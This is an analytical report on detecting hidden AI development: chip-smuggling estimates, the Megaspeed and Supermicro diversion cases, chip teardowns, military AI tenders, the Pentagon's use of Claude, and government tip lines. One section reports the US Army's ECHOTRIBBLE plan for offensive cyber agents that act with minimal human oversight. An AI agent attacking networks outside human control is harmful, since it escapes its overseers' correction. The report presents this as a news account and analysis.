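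Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. For that year, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Epoch then adds chips that buyers arranged to import without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

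Epoch's headline estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, combines the two estimates and gives more weight to diversion. The agreement between them is somewhat reassuring, but they share evidence. Several cases appear in both, and Supermicro products turned up repeatedly in a *Financial Times* investigation of the Chinese market that the resale figure draws on. Epoch also notes that averaging the two simulations narrows the range. If they share mistakes, the true uncertainty is wider.

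Earlier estimates do not settle the matter either. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from them, and another analyst, Aqib Zakaria, used their 2024 figure as the starting point for a 2025 estimate. Because the three estimates are related, their similarity is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

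Epoch's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power. It would be nearer a quarter of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, which also includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The median is about 18 times the number required for a 90-day training run at the American states' threshold. But the chips are not in one place. Dealers described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, so a large national total is weak evidence for any particular hidden project.

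### Contracts, customs records and payments

Investigators can sometimes identify buyers from documents, which they can't do from an estimate of the total. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement records, trade data from Southeast Asia, and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

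The contracts are public because the buyers are public bodies. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives examples. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract that included four A100 chips for a "refined communications management platform". The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. C4ADS found that such chips are often part of large orders for many products, where a regulator could easily overlook them.

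These records are good evidence of who wanted restricted chips, but weaker evidence of smuggling. Nvidia sold A100s to China legally until October 2022, and Epoch thinks Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 per cent of all A100s before then, so a supplier in 2025 could have been selling old stock. Old stock could also explain Shanghai Maritime University's request for two A800s, a model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and sold there legally until late 2023. That request was a tender, and the university may never have received the chips. Legally imported old stock can't explain records of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States never cleared for China.

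C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade, since it includes only chips that the documents name. The 50 shipments are worth about half of one per cent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. Public records can show that a route exists, and occasionally who receives the chips, but a small total is not evidence that few chips are moving.

Bank records can expose a sale when the goods and the customer don't match, such as when an estate agent buys servers. US prosecutors said in November 2025 that Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled any property, had helped export 400 A100 chips to China, and that the people involved had received more than $3.8 million in transfers from China. Since 2022, the US Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security have asked banks to report payments that suggest evasion of export controls. But only two of the eight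 treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence, while seven include a register of where chips are.

Whether a chip sale is legal depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. An unlicensed sale to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent can therefore break American rules even if the chips never leave Southeast Asia. C4ADS tried to establish whether Megaspeed, the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, had such a parent, but concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

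### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that keeps Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference, some 50,000 chips, is more than a third of the imports.

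Megaspeed has denied breaking export rules, and Nvidia has said that its visits found the chips where they were supposed to be. Nvidia's statement covers only the chips its staff saw. The others could have been in transit, in a warehouse, or at a site that the count missed. But idle chips are expensive, and Epoch argues in its work on CoreWeave that this is why cloud companies avoid buying far ahead of their power supply. The longer the chips remain unaccounted for, the less likely the innocent explanations become.

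Investigators could also look for the missing chips' electricity use. The 50,000 chips would together draw roughly 100 megawatts when running if four-fifths are Blackwells, as Epoch assumes. Satellite images could easily reveal a single site using that much power, but would probably miss chips spread over a hundred sites.

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains why they have found it hard to finish. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. Declarations made in Singapore could not show this, so the police needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up. They asked Supermicro, a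 supplier, for information and say they got limited cooperation, then asked the American authorities for help several times and received little. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports Supermicro's reply that it had been responsive to Singapore.

On 24 June 2025 American officials inspected Megaspeed with its consent, and Singapore's police interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang, and took her passport. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their inquiry into the company and six other people continues.

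The American inquiry had begun in 2024, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, which cites Reuters. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to sell to them and will probably not get one. The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* says the department cited a risk of diversion, which is easier to show than actual diversion. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the same week that the US had not provided all the information Singapore requested.

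The Straits Times also reports that Nvidia is still investigating reports that foreign intelligence targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, which complicates the company's use as a source. Any seller has a commercial reason to find its customer's chips in place, so the 50,000-chip shortfall in Nvidia's own catalogue is harder to dismiss. The shortfall does not show where those chips went.

### The DeepSeek report and the Supermicro case

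In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, cited six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that the Chinese company DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. They said the chips had first gone to data centres in countries that could buy them legally, where the servers were dismantled and the parts sent on to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the servers were dismantled after server companies had inspected the equipment. Bloomberg was summarising The Information's article, so it does not count as a second source.

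Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched". It said it had seen no evidence of sham data centres built to deceive it, had received no tips about them, and pursued any tip it got. The absence of tips was weak evidence against the story, because people who profit from smuggling have little reason to inform the manufacturer. The story's six sources were better evidence, though readers could not tell whether all six had seen the chips or some had heard about them from the others.

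Three months later, on 19 March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described a scheme with some of the same features. It announced charges against three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant.

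Prosecutors allege that the three defendants had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, and that most of them then went to Chinese buyers. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reports that about half a billion dollars' worth went to China in roughly three weeks in spring 2025. The charges give no figure for how much of the rest arrived there.

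Several checks failed to stop the alleged smuggling. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that Supermicro's compliance staff began an audit in late 2024, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" colleague to carry it out. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang allegedly filled the customer's warehouses with non-working replicas. The audit recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses while, prosecutors say, Supermicro's compliance worker was elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by the customer. In December 2025, the month of the DeepSeek report, an officer from the Bureau of Industry and Security came to check, and Sun allegedly used replicas again.

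If that account is right, Supermicro and the government learned almost nothing from a passed inspection. They might have learned more from the sales figures. By Supermicro's 2024 financial year the customer was its eleventh largest, with $99.7 million in purchases, and prosecutors say it had no capacity to store or use the quantities it went on to buy. An auditor could have asked how many megawatts of power the customer had and compared the answer with the number of servers.

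Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, which gave 2 November as the date of Liaw's trial. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says the court has moved the trial to March 2027. Patel's account is thinly sourced, but a delay would fit with Mint still describing the allegations as unproven in mid-November. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, since people rarely admit without cause to crimes that carry long prison terms, but it doesn't show what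 Liaw knew.

The case makes the DeepSeek report more believable without confirming it. It suggests that people were moving Blackwell servers to China in bulk through a third country and going to great trouble to deceive inspectors, which is the part Nvidia had found far-fetched. But The Information's sources described real servers that left after passing inspection, whereas prosecutors describe replicas standing in for servers that had already gone. Published accounts of the charges do not identify DeepSeek as a customer. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the servers went to Alibaba, another Chinese technology company, which denies receiving them.

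Prosecutors have not said publicly whether a tip started the investigation. Epoch notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment became public, so officials had suspicions early. The Justice Department had also opened an inquiry into Supermicro's accounts in 2024 after allegations from a former employee, but nothing on the public record connects it to the export case. Supermicro says prosecutors told it of the indictment on the day they unsealed it, according to The Standard's *US charges 3 people tied to Super Micro Computer*. Until more comes out, the case cannot fairly be counted as a success for informants, sales records or inspections.

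### Taking chips apart

Paperwork and warehouse inspections can mislead, but a chip's physical structure is very hard to fake. Laboratories open the package, photograph the silicon layer by layer under a microscope, and measure the circuits. Manufacturers use different dimensions and materials, so these measurements can identify the factory even when the label does not.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that does this work commercially, found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. TSMC had said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American restrictions took effect. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. A year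 after the first finding, TechInsights found TSMC silicon in the newer Ascend 910C too, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The finding was strong evidence of where the silicon came from, and it did not depend on anyone's honesty. It was much weaker evidence of quantity, because a laboratory opens only a handful of chips, and those may come from an unrepresentative batch. An estimate of the total came from government officials, who told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces of silicon for Huawei's chips. A teardown also does not show when the silicon was sold. TSMC parts in a chip from 2025 could come from a stockpile that Huawei built up before TSMC cut Sophgo off.

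The discovery also exposes a flaw in chip accounting. TSMC had recorded a sale to a customer it was allowed to supply, while analysts who counted Ascend chips as Chinese production were attributing work done in Taiwan to China's factories. A search of sales records alone would not have revealed the problem, because they gave a false name for the buyer.

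## Reading contracts, research papers and court filings for military AI

A small team can adapt an existing AI model on a few machines, without a large building or a suspicious order of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

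An army that wants military AI has to fund it, specify what to build, and hire people. Those steps produce documents, and a surprising number of them are public.

### The records a software project leaves

Budgets are the broadest of these records. The American budget law of 2025 set aside $250 million to expand AI at a Cyber Command centre, according to Euronews. A line like that shows that legislators approved the spending, but rarely what systems it will fund.

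Tenders are more specific, because a company can't bid without knowing what the customer wants. An award notice then names the winner and often the price. A contract's length can also suggest how far a project has got. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* says an earlier shift from short experimental contracts to multiyear ones probably meant that American agencies were moving from trials to use. Stronger evidence usually comes from people. The US Army signed a $98.9 million contract with a start-up called TurbineOne for software that helps soldiers spot threats. The Independent's *The Army’s adding AI to soldiers’ phones and laptops* reported that one unit at a time was receiving it, which the contract alone would not have shown.

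Job adverts can reveal the skills, security clearance and location that a project needs, and employees' online CVs sometimes reveal more. In 2015 an activist group, Transparency Toolkit, published ICWatch, a searchable collection of about 27,000 LinkedIn profiles of people in American intelligence work. Some profiles listed the codenames of secret programmes. An advert is weaker evidence than a CV because the employer may never fill the post, but people also exaggerate on CVs.

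Tracking staff moves is most useful when few people can do the work. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the most powerful models, so an intelligence service could follow many of them by name and notice if a group left their jobs together. It could not do this for targeting software, which far more programmers could write.

Patents and research papers contain technical details and list the authors' employers. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, so the information is old when it appears, and governments keep some applications secret. The United States has more than 5,000 invention secrecy orders in force. Papers come out faster, and the IAEA routinely collects scientific literature for its safeguards work. Scher thinks this would also work for AI, though mainly against people who are not trying hard to hide.

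### ECHOTRIBBLE

On 19 October 2026 The Intercept, an American investigative news site, reported that the US Army wanted AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to find and disable targets inside an adversary's computer networks. Army Cyber Command is running the project, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence non-profit in Georgia that connects the Army with companies. The reporter, Sam Biddle, pieced the plan together from documents written for potential contractors, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*.

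| Document | Date | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Slides shown to vendors | 24 June 2026 | An example of a mission against another network |
| Notice on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting site | 16 July 2026 | The Army wants papers on a tool that can "neutralize" threats or targets |
| The non-profit's project page | Not given | The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" |
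| Question-and-answer sheet for contractors | Not given | The missions are mainly offensive |

The question sheet matters most because it rules out reading ECHOTRIBBLE as a defensive tool. In it, the organisers told contractors that they mainly had attacks in mind and explained what they meant by neutralising a target. Someone who read only the July notice could have thought the tool was meant to clear intruders from the Army's own computers. The Army was buying something like that at the same time. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* describes Project Griffin, which seeks agents that detect and respond to malicious activity on Army networks.

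Accounts differ on how secret the papers were. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* calls them leaked. Help Net Security writes that the Army circulated them to contractors, and Geekweek's Polish report *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów* says the non-profit itself made them available. The notice and the project page were public. The difference matters to a foreign government assessing the story, because anyone can check a public notice, but trust in a leaked document depends on who leaked it.

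Together the documents are close to conclusive evidence that Army Cyber Command wanted this tool for attack, and it went on to judge proposals for it. Companies sent in 65 papers, which the organisers cut to five in early October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, a French report, adds that the organisers chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract, although Tom's Hardware still treated the final choice as open.

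The documents are very weak evidence that a working tool exists. They all come from people who were asking for something to be built, so their agreement is no evidence that anyone can build it. The candidates were still competing twelve weeks after the notice, so this project is unlikely to have produced a finished tool by then. A vendor might already have had most of the software, and the Army might have a separate classified tool, but neither would appear in documents written to attract bidders.

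How much control humans will have is also unclear. On 12 October the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a human was in the loop for all of its work with agents "right now". This is consistent with the project page, because he was describing current work and the page sets a requirement for a future tool. He also said that the command would give agents more autonomy as they proved themselves. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions.

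### What Chinese military tenders show

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is far more secretive than the US military, but it publishes large numbers of tenders to attract bids from commercial companies that have not worked for it before. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has done the largest public studies of these tenders.

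*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out and translate the documents, then read a large share of them and checked the Chinese originals. The requests included software to help commanders make decisions, tools for finding ships and submarines, systems for generating deepfakes, and a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the researchers infer that the military is trying out many ideas and does not expect all of them to work.

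Award notices identify the suppliers. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations from the same two years. They looked up the 338 organisations with at least two awards on company websites and in business registers, and nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so these contracts are a tiny part of it.

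The studies miss some military AI projects. Neither covers classified contracts, and the requests include no major weapons systems. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may get later ones by private invitation, so a project can drop out of the public record just when it starts to succeed. The studies may also count projects that don't involve AI. CSET included purchases that "may" involve it, and Probasco and colleagues kept some requests for cyber software that didn't mention AI, on the reasonable assumption that systems handling so much data would use it.

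Even a precise request does not show whether the buyer received the goods. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite a military laboratory that requested sixteen restricted H100 chips in May 2025. They use such requests to argue for tighter export controls, but acknowledge that the documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* also notes that the records do not indicate whether the restricted hardware reached the military.

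*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found dozens of procurement notices over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. That is a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day for goods of every kind. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an article that TechCentral carried as *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). According to the copy in The Jerusalem Post, the review found a dozen tenders that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

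Reuters therefore partly confirms Jamestown, though it had Jamestown's report in advance and could not verify all the tenders in it, as Taipei Times (2025) noted. The three newspapers printed the same Reuters article, so they count as one source. The CSET and Jamestown studies also both rest on notices the PLA published, so any error in those notices could affect both.

Somebody could plant false procurement notices. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells threat intelligence, thinks the PLA probably worries that foreign services will use AI to make convincing fakes that mislead its open-source analysts, and adds that China could do the same to others. Thousands of fake tenders would be hard to keep up, because real companies bid on tenders and the award notices alone list 3,789 organisations as bidders. A handful of fakes would be much harder to notice, so a single startling tender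 deserves more suspicion than a pattern across hundreds.

Military research papers contain criticism, which tenders lack. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy who found DeepSeek's largest model too big for small unmanned vehicles, and its more compact one prone to unstable advice, including overly aggressive choices of target. The experts had little to gain from these criticisms, which makes them more believable than a contractor praising its own product. The criticisms also suggest that someone had at least tested the models for military tasks.

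Public evidence that Chinese units rely on AI in operations is thin. But two experts went too far when they told Euronews in the spring of 2026 that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military in any way. That claim was too strong given the tenders, the papers and a vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025, which TechCentral says ran on DeepSeek.

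### How the military use of Claude became public

Evidence that the American military used AI in operations came out through news reports and a dispute. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and with OpenAI, Google and xAI had been public since July 2025. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. The public could know that the military had access to Claude, but not how the military used it.

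Early in 2026 American media reported that Claude had helped with the January operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Euronews recounts similar reports that followed about preparations for an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which relies on the magazine *WIRED*, adds that Anthropic's technology was used in planning operations in Iran through a system built by Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

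The military's use of Claude set off a dispute with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026). Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled the contract, said it would phase Claude out over six months, and signed with OpenAI within hours. A court later allowed the administration to ban Anthropic, according to a headline on RBC-Ukraine's website.

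During the argument, Anthropic said publicly that Claude ran throughout the government's classified networks and did intelligence analysis for the department. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the phase-out, which makes sense only if the military was using Claude. Two parties in open conflict had no reason to invent the same fact, so their statements are much better evidence of use than the original press reports.

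This evidence does not show what Claude did in either operation. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested to Euronews that it did more mundane work, such as collecting or analysing satellite images, and that people then interpreted the results. That is an informed guess. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that this kind of software works through an interface, so outsiders can't see it in use as they could a new type of ammunition.

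American contract data would not have filled the gap. Anthropic's deal was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract the Pentagon uses for prototypes. Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*, found that USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, omitted these agreements. Officials also temporarily blocked anonymous access to the underlying database in January 2025 without announcing it.

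### Inferring secrecy from silence

An absence of documents can be a clue. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and he expected foreign physicists to respond. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he checked recent Western journals in the university library at Voronezh. He found nothing about nuclear fission, and the leading fission physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb.

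Flyorov was right, as American physicists and journal editors had begun holding back papers on fission in 1940. His inference was sound because physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the later lack of them stood out. Many physicists had moved to radar work during the war, but that would hardly explain the absence of papers on such an exciting subject.

The reasoning can be put as a formula. If a group publishes an average of λ papers a month at random times, the chance that it publishes nothing for t months is

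P(silence) = e^(−λt)

A group that averages one paper a month has about a 5 per cent chance of publishing nothing in any three-month period, so an analyst watching 1,000 such groups would see about 50 go quiet by chance. For a group that averages two papers a year, the chance is 61 per cent, so its silence means almost nothing. Flyorov noticed silence across a whole field, which is much better evidence than one quiet laboratory.

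Silence is also weak evidence of how much progress a programme has made. When Flyorov wrote his letter, nobody had built a working nuclear reactor, and Germany's army classified its uranium research without coming close to a bomb. Historians disagree about how much the letter influenced Stalin, since Soviet spies had sent Moscow papers on the British bomb project in the autumn of 1941. Moscow therefore had a second, far more detailed source of evidence when it restarted its uranium research in September 1942.

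In AI, silence is weaker evidence of a military programme because companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI withheld the size and training details of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition as well as safety. It would be more telling if Chinese researchers who had published steadily on drone swarms all stopped in the same year but kept publishing on other subjects.

Foreign analysts can also lose access to documents that nobody has classified. Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, describes a "Reverse Great Firewall", in which Chinese government bodies block foreign access to websites inside China. Local offices often do this on their own initiative, under pressure from above to improve cybersecurity and partly out of concern about foreign open-source analysis. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. An analyst who saw fewer tenders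 in 2026 than in 2024 could not tell from that alone whether the PLA was buying less, hiding more or blocking foreign visitors.

### When the evidence is too thin

In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and household devices, on a list of companies with ties to China's military. The listing would have required Americans to stop investing in the company. Xiaomi sued, and on 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington blocked the listing while the case went on.

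The Pentagon had relied mainly on two facts. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for his contribution to Chinese socialism, and the company planned large investments in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations. Hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award, and the judge observed that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. Both facts were true, but they were almost as likely to be true of a phone company with no military connections, so they were very weak evidence that Xiaomi had any.

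In his preliminary ruling, Contreras found that the Pentagon probably could not show that the Chinese military owned, controlled or was affiliated with Xiaomi, which the law required for a listing. He did not find that Xiaomi had no military ties. The Pentagon agreed in May to take Xiaomi off the list.

CSET's award notices are better evidence than an award to a founder, because they record sales to the military. But a sale doesn't show that the military controls the company, and a company that once sold the army data-labelling software would look much the same in a list of 1,560 winners as one that builds targeting systems. SecurityWeek reports a similar gap in research on cybersecurity firms that the PLA had barred from bidding. The firms had long-standing ties to the military, but nobody had publicly linked them to running hacking groups.

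The Pentagon had listed Xiaomi under an older law. The law it now uses, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry. In September 2025 another judge of the same court upheld the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI under the newer law. He rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments but accepted that DJI's products had substantial military as well as civilian uses.

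## How tips reach governments and how many prove useful

Contracts and research papers rarely show what a finished system does or whether anyone relies on it. The people who built it may know both, so a government can learn more from one insider who volunteers information than from a year of reading tenders. But governments also receive tips from a great many people who know nothing useful.

### Routes

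The oldest way to pass on a tip is to approach an embassy or its staff, which is dangerous when the host state watches the building. Intelligence services now also accept some tips online. In October 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin, Persian and Korean for reaching it over Tor, a network that hides a user's location. MI6 opened a similar portal in September 2025. Regulators run telephone hotlines and web forms. Some people write letters, as Hans Ferdinand Mayer did in Oslo.

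Many tips reach governments through intermediaries. Lawyers who work for a share of any reward have a reason to turn away weak cases, so they filter out some poor tips before the government sees them. Legislators also receive tips, sometimes from rival firms. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using the outputs of American models to train its own. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the accusation, but it also had records of its customers' activity that no outsider could see.

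Tips can also reach governments through journalists, though this route sometimes fails. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, took documents about Soviet spying to a local newspaper, which sent him away. Canadian officials also turned him away the next day, and took him in only after men from the embassy had broken into his flat.

Exile groups collect information from contacts at home and publish it for political ends. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, named a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors went there in February 2003 and found a plant for enriching uranium. Outsiders still disagree about whether the group's own contacts discovered the site or an intelligence service told the group about it. A government that gets a tip through an intermediary may never learn who the original source was.

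### What happens at intake

The receiving office first records when the tip arrived and what it contained. Where the law provides for rewards, officials may need the date to decide which of two people reported first. The EU's whistleblower directive normally requires an authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

Staff then sort the tips by subject and urgency. They first try to establish whether the person exists and holds the job they claim, and whether someone in that job could have seen what they describe. A cleaner at a data centre could truthfully report the number of racks but would rarely know which model was training on them. Staff cannot check the identity of an anonymous source, so they have to rely on details they can verify without knowing who sent the tip.

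Finally, the office refers the tip to whoever can act on it. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's national tip line that a young man named Nikolas Cruz might attack a school. The call centre logged the warning but did not pass it to the FBI's Miami office for investigation. The next month Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

AI tips could easily go astray in the same way, because different bodies handle different kinds of tip. In the United States, a report of smuggled chips should go to the Commerce Department, and a report about a foreign military laboratory should go to an intelligence service. In Europe, a report of an unnotified model should go to the European Commission's AI Office. An engineer may not know which body to contact, and a clerk at one may not recognise a tip meant for another.

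### What the SEC's numbers mean

The best public figures on tips come from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case. It received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is one person rewarded for every 560 tips, though more than one tip in 560 may have been useful.

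About 12,000 of the tips came from two people. The same pair had sent roughly 14,000 the year before and 7,000 the year before that, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

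Total tips rose by 8 per cent in 2025, but tips from everyone except the two people rose by more than a third. Leaving those two out also lowers the number of tips per person rewarded to about 310.

The awards also went to older tips, because the SEC takes years to investigate, win or settle a case, and then decide who deserves a share. It received only about 5,200 tips in 2019. If the 2025 awards mostly went to people who sent tips around then, the rate would be nearer one award per 110 tips.

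Many useful tips earn no award. The SEC can pay only when penalties exceed $1 million, so someone who accurately reports a smaller fraud gets nothing. In one 2025 case it approved an award for a person who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, then paid nothing because it had not collected any money. It also refused awards to 275 people. Its grounds for refusal include some that do not imply the tip was false, such as that staff did not use the information in the case, or that the person came forward only after an official inquiry had reached them.

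Calculating the true success rate would require following every tip from a single year until the last case closed and counting those that helped. The SEC does not publish such a count. The crude ratio almost certainly understates the share of tips that are useful, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

People with a stake in the programme interpret the same figures differently. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) finds grounds for "cautious optimism" by adding 82 preliminary recommendations to the 31 cases in which the SEC granted awards. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) notes that the SEC paid out $171 million during the year, $110.3 million of it for earlier awards, while its workforce shrank by 17 per cent. Both law firms represent whistleblowers, so they gain if potential clients believe the programme pays. Companies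 under investigation benefit if officials believe most tips are useless. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), which advises companies, calls the $60 million a steep decline and suggests closer scrutiny of claims as one explanation.

### Lawsuits built from public data

Under the American False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds. The Justice Department reviews the suit and can take it over, leave the person to pursue it, or seek its dismissal. The department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* counted 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, up from the previous record of 980 in 2024. Its *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) reported more than 780 in roughly the first seven months of fiscal 2026, a pace of about 1,340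 a year.

More than 45 per cent of the suits since fiscal 2024 have come from "data miners", people or companies who search public data for signs of fraud and have no inside knowledge. AI is helping them, but its share of the increase is unclear. In Bantz (2026), *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, Scott Marrah, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says complaints that used to run to a paragraph now fill 10 to 20 pages with citations, which he takes as a clear sign of AI. Paul Perkins, a former Justice Department official, also credits AI and data analytics with part of the growth, in Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Both lawyers handle these cases for firms that defend companies, and they offer impressions without counting AI-written complaints. Data can also be mined without AI.

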